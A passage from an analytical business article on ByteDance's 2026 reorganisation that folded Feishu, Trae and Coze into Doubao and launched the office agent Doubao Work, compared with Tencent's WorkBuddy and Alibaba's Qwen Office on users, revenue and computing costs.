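Before he moved to human resources in 2022, Zhao ran ByteDance's shared user-growth department and Pangle, which places advertisements in other companies' apps. According to IT之家's summary, LatePost wrote that he "still" valued output per employee after he came to Doubao, and that he pushed the September cuts. The word "still" implies a habit from earlier jobs. Growth and advertising could encourage such a habit, because managers there can compare what they spend with the users or revenue it brings in. But this is LatePost's judgement, and Zhao does not appear to have explained his reasons in public.

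The timing suggests that saving on staff was not Zhao's only reason for shrinking the session team. The team handled strategy, and Doubao's model-strategy manager had reported to Zhao from the start, so he probably had authority over the team for a year before it shrank. LatePost reported the change four weeks after the launch of Doubao Work, when Zhao had a new product to staff.

### Feishu joins Doubao

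Until 30 July 2026, Feishu was one of ByteDance's six main business units, alongside Douyin, TikTok, Volcano Engine, the education unit Dali and the games unit Nuverse. The head of each reported directly to the chief executive, Liang Rubo, according to Caixin (2026). The merger put Feishu's head, Xie Xin, under Zhao. Xie had led the work on Feishu and its forerunner since 2016, while Zhao had run Doubao's product for ten months. 每日经济新闻 reported that Feishu's head of sales, Lin Chan, and its head of strategy and marketing, Shi Zhijun, moved to Tan Dai's new sales organisation.

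ByteDance said the reorganization was meant to bring closer cooperation on products for office work. 钛媒体's *字节调整飞书、火山、豆包组织架构，ToB业务走向一体化* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese business and technology outlet, called it the company's biggest change to its business-customer operations since 2021 and attributed it largely to AI agents. If an employee asks an agent to prepare a renewal offer for a client, the agent needs a capable model and computing power, which Volcano Engine can supply. It also needs the old contract, the messages about it, and the permissions that determine whether the employee may see the price, all of which are in Feishu.

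Alibaba had tried something similar in 2020, when it combined its workplace app DingTalk with its cloud business. 钛媒体 reported that some people in the industry later judged the move premature, because each product could bring in customers for the other but worked without it. An agent that acts on company documents needs both kinds of product.

### What Liang Rubo told staff

Liang explained the merger at an all-staff meeting on 6 August. According to IT之家 (2026), which cited the business site Huxiu, he said that AI for productivity had developed faster than expected and that business customers had become more important. More than 90 percent of Feishu's new customers were also buying its AI products. He said that Doubao had remained competitive among consumer apps and that Seedance was still among the best video models, but that the top foreign companies had widened their lead in language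 models. ByteDance would keep developing its own models and accept being behind for a while.

The number of people using office AI did not yet support Liang's optimism. QuestMobile's count of monthly users stayed between 102 and 107 million from January to July, according to *千问办公多端月活第一背后* (2026), an article on 数智前线, a Chinese business-technology site that is friendly to Alibaba. But 聯合新聞網 reported that the research firm Analysys found monthly visits to 17 desktop office agents had tripled between March and June, from 20 million to 60 million. Both figures could be right if a small group of users had taken up agents and were using them heavily. The sales to Feishu's customers are also evidence for Liang's view, though a customer who buys an AI product along with other software may hardly use it.

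The gap in language models matters more for office tasks than for chat. An agent may take 20 steps to finish a job, and one mistake can spoil the result. If each step succeeds 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the job succeeds 67 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent if each step succeeds 99.5 percent of the time. In a chat, the difference between those two models might be hard to notice.

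ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the AI staff that matching companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would take until at least 2029 or 2030, according to IT之家's *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似 Meta Muse 的 AI 助手*, a summary of a November Bloomberg report. Zhu Wenjia, whose department at Seed trains the chat models, said on 3 December that ByteDance was still clearly behind. He added that AI had improved at coding faster than the company expected, which had also sped up the development of general agents, IT之家 reported.

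Meanwhile, ByteDance lets customers use other companies' models. On 12 November it added versions of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek to Doubao Work (李, 2026, *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元*). This means ByteDance can staff an office product without waiting for Seed to catch up. It is not necessarily a sign of distress, since Tencent's office agent also offers outside models.

### Trae, Coze and Doubao Work

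In late August ByteDance moved the teams behind Trae, its coding tool, and Coze, its tool for building agents, into the Doubao organisation. Exame, summarising Bloomberg, described the move as preparation to compete with Tencent. The change may have been smaller than it looked, because 钛媒体 had reported in July that the business editions of both tools already belonged to Doubao, with their sales under Volcano Engine.

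Doubao Work followed on 25 August. It writes reports, builds spreadsheets and edits slides, and with permission it can operate a browser or other programs on the user's computer. Long tasks can continue on a remote machine after the user's computer is off. People who log in with a Feishu account give it access to the chats, documents and calendars they are allowed to see, according to 站长之家's *字节跳动发布全新Agent产品与品牌“豆包工作”*. ByteDance offered everyone a free 30-day subscription at launch. It also turned the entry point for Doubao's enterprise edition inside Feishu into one for Doubao Work, so the new product started with some existing users.

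The reorganisation continued after the dispute over the chat team. ByteDance merged Trae's two products on 9 October and converted Trae accounts into shared Doubao and Feishu accounts on 18 November, according to IT之家's *11 月 18 日起，字节 TRAE 账号将自动升级为豆包飞书账号* (2026). IT之家 reported that ByteDance planned to stop selling Coze's enterprise edition to new customers on 30 November. Coze is to become a light version of Trae from 11 December and keep its existing functions, according to IT之家's *字节“扣子”品牌 12 月 11 日起将升级为 TRAE 轻量版，纳入 TRAE 产品与生态体系* (2026).

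In late November, ByteDance also moved the engineers of Volcano Ark, the platform through which customers call the Doubao models, from Volcano Engine into Seed. The sales staff stayed at Volcano Engine, DoNews reported. ByteDance had split Feishu the same way in July, moving the people who build the product to one organisation and those who sell it to Tan Dai.

| Date | Who moved | Before | After |
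|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Zhao Qi | Hua Wei, human resources | Zhu Jun, Flow |
| September 2025 | Managers of Doubao's desktop, mobile and model-strategy products | Not stated, probably Zhu Jun | Zhao Qi |
| 30 July 2026 | Xie Xin, head of Feishu | Liang Rubo | Zhao Qi |
| 30 July 2026 | Lin Chan and Shi Zhijun, Feishu sales and marketing | Feishu, under Xie Xin | Tan Dai |
| August 2026 | Trae and Coze teams | Not stated | Doubao organisation, manager not stated |
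| November 2026 | Wu Di, head of Volcano Ark | Volcano Engine, under Tan Dai | Xiang Liang at Seed, with a dotted line to Tan Dai |

The transfer of 11 people that Liu Xing described is small compared with these moves. The two destinations he named, transactions and Doubao Work, fit the direction Liang had described in August.

### Tencent and Alibaba made the same move

To attract consumers at the Lunar New Year, Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan through Yuanbao, Alibaba budgeted 3 billion for Qwen, and ByteDance bought an exclusive partnership with the state broadcaster's gala. Yicai Global put Doubao's peak at 145 million daily users, about twice Qwen's, and wrote that the traffic faded almost as fast as it came. That was a fair description of Yuanbao, but Doubao's monthly audience kept growing.

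Tencent had launched its office agent, WorkBuddy, in March. Over the summer it moved QClaw, an agent that operates computers remotely, into the same part of the company as WorkBuddy, and TechNode reported in September that QClaw would close on 24 December. In November Tencent's president, Martin Lau (刘炽平), said that Yuanbao had been less successful than expected and that the company had sharply cut spending on it, according to IT之家.

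Alibaba combined three agents into Qwen Office (千问办公, also translated as Qwen Work) and opened it for public testing on 3 August. A week later it began charging 19 to 128 yuan a month. Qwen Office passed 30 million users in its first month, more than half of them from businesses, according to *千问办公上线首月用户数突破3000万，企业用户占比过半* (叶, 2026).

Alibaba's accounts show why business customers appeal to these companies. In the quarter to September, its cloud division earned 8.8 billion yuan on one measure of operating profit, more than twice as much as a year earlier. The division that includes its AI laboratories and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on the same measure, up from 3.4 billion. Alibaba blamed greater investment in AI and the cost of running the Qwen app, according to Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026). The comparison somewhat favours the cloud division, since the other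 division also pays for research.

Tencent's results are less encouraging for office agents. Its new AI products, including WorkBuddy, reduced operating profit by 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter and 15.2 billion in the third. The cost rose even as Tencent cut Yuanbao's budget and WorkBuddy's revenue grew more than fivefold from one quarter to the next.

Three rivals turned to office products within a few weeks of one another, which Zhao's views on staffing cannot explain. Semafor's *Chinese AI companies aim to serve businesses* attributed the shift to an industry-wide search for profit. Zhao may have decided who moved and how many jobs to cut, but ByteDance would probably have moved some staff to office products under another manager too.

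Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are all still developing consumer products. Tencent is testing Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat that already has 30 million daily users. Alibaba introduced a personal agent called Qwen Go! in October, and ByteDance plans to add the abilities of its own agent, Xiaodou, to the Doubao app over time, 世界新聞網 reported. These products try to complete errands, such as checking whether a voucher has become cheaper, so the companies are moving away from plain conversation in their consumer products as well.

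### Does chat still set one product apart from another?

Some commentators also attribute the shift to chat apps becoming interchangeable. The commentary by 字母榜 cited evidence that models' answers were growing alike and that consumers barely noticed improvements. AICPB's founder said in June that users could still switch apps easily. By his count, reported by 聯合新聞網, Qwen gained more than 13 million monthly users in May, when Doubao's audience dipped after news of its paid plans.

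The May figures are weak evidence that users switched from Doubao to Qwen. Qwen gained more than twice as many users as Doubao lost, so most of its growth must have come from elsewhere, and people can keep both apps. QuestMobile's estimates for Qwen hardly changed between March and June.

Users do not seem to see chat apps as fully interchangeable, since the apps' audiences have diverged widely. In the year to June 2026, Doubao's monthly users rose by 172 percent while DeepSeek's fell by 20 percent, though both apps were free for everyday use. Time spent in the two apps also moved in opposite directions over the summer. Yuanbao had only 49.8 million monthly users in June, according to Caixin's chart of QuestMobile data, despite Tencent's giveaway and the app's promotion in WeChat.

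Doubao's growth does not prove that its conversation is better, because Douyin sends it users, its image and video tools attract others, and people tend to keep using an app they know. A more accurate claim would be that further improvements in everyday answers may no longer win many users from rivals. That would be enough to justify a smaller chat team. A live experiment could test this, but ByteDance has published none.

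Customers choose office agents mainly by the software they already use, a Gartner analyst said, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸消費雙11戰場擴大中 AI辦公爭取電商*, so an agent's quality may matter less. A company whose data is in DingTalk and Alibaba's cloud will tend to pick Qwen Office. QuestMobile found that only 0.84 percent of the combined users of DingTalk, Feishu and Tencent's WeCom use all three. This makes office customers harder to lose than chat users, but also harder to win from competitors. ByteDance's prospects therefore depend heavily on how many companies use Feishu.

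### Doubao Work's first three months

On 18 November, ByteDance announced that Doubao Work had 8 million daily users and reported more than 2 billion yuan in annualised revenue from business customers. It released the figures at 19:57, three minutes before Tencent's results call (降噪NoNoise, 2026, *腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy*). Tencent then said that WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users and over $500 million (about 3.3 billion yuan) in annualised revenue.

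QuestMobile's figures for October put Doubao Work further behind. They come from 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026).

| Product | Monthly users, October (QuestMobile) | Daily users, November (company) | Annualised revenue, November (company) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Office | 46.7 million | No figure found | No figure found |
| WorkBuddy | 36.7 million | Over 10 million | Over $500 million |
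| Doubao Work | 19.3 million | Over 8 million | Over 2 billion yuan, business customers only |

The monthly totals probably count some people twice. QuestMobile put the whole market at 193 million users in October, up 84 percent from July. That is roughly the sum of its counts for mobile devices (more than 110 million) and computers (82.3 million), so someone who uses both seems to count as two users. The growth since July may also include people who were already using an older product under a different name.

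Daily users were about 42 percent of monthly users for Doubao Work and 27 percent for WorkBuddy. Doubao Work's users may be more loyal, or the gap may come from how the figures were compiled. The ratios combine company figures from November with outside estimates from October, and the two companies may define a daily user differently. For example, one company might count opening a document tool inside Feishu as use while the other does not.

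Doubao Work has eight million daily users, 4 percent of the Doubao app's 200 million. The app gained more than 32 million monthly users between June and September. Doubao Work's revenue of two billion yuan a year is about 5.5 million yuan a day, at least five times what LatePost estimated for the whole app in June, before subscriptions began. That is roughly 68 fen a day per daily user, compared with less than half a fen for the app. It is unclear from press reports whether this revenue includes money that companies were already paying for Feishu.

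Revenue on this scale doesn't guarantee a profit, because agents use far more computing than chat. WorkBuddy's users consume over 100 trillion tokens a day, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026), or about 10 million each. On revenue of roughly 9 million yuan a day, Tencent earns about 9 fen per million tokens, while ByteDance's language-model business as a whole averaged about 40 fen in the summer. Much of an agent's work is rereading the same files, which caching makes cheaper, so Tencent isn't necessarily losing money on every task. But moving from chat to office agents doesn't remove the problem of computing costs.

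Business demand is still uncertain. The research firm IDC found that 60 percent of Chinese companies were still learning about agents, evaluating them or running trials, and only 18 percent had put them into core work. An executive at the AI company AInnovation told Yicai that Chinese firms were not yet used to paying for online software. On 3 December ByteDance gave business customers access to an "AI colleague", an agent shared by a team, with its own name, department and line manager in Feishu. IT之家 reported that more than 1,000 companies had connected to it, including Bosch China and the noodle maker Master Kong. New business customers get 14 days free, so the number who pay won't be clear until at least the new year.
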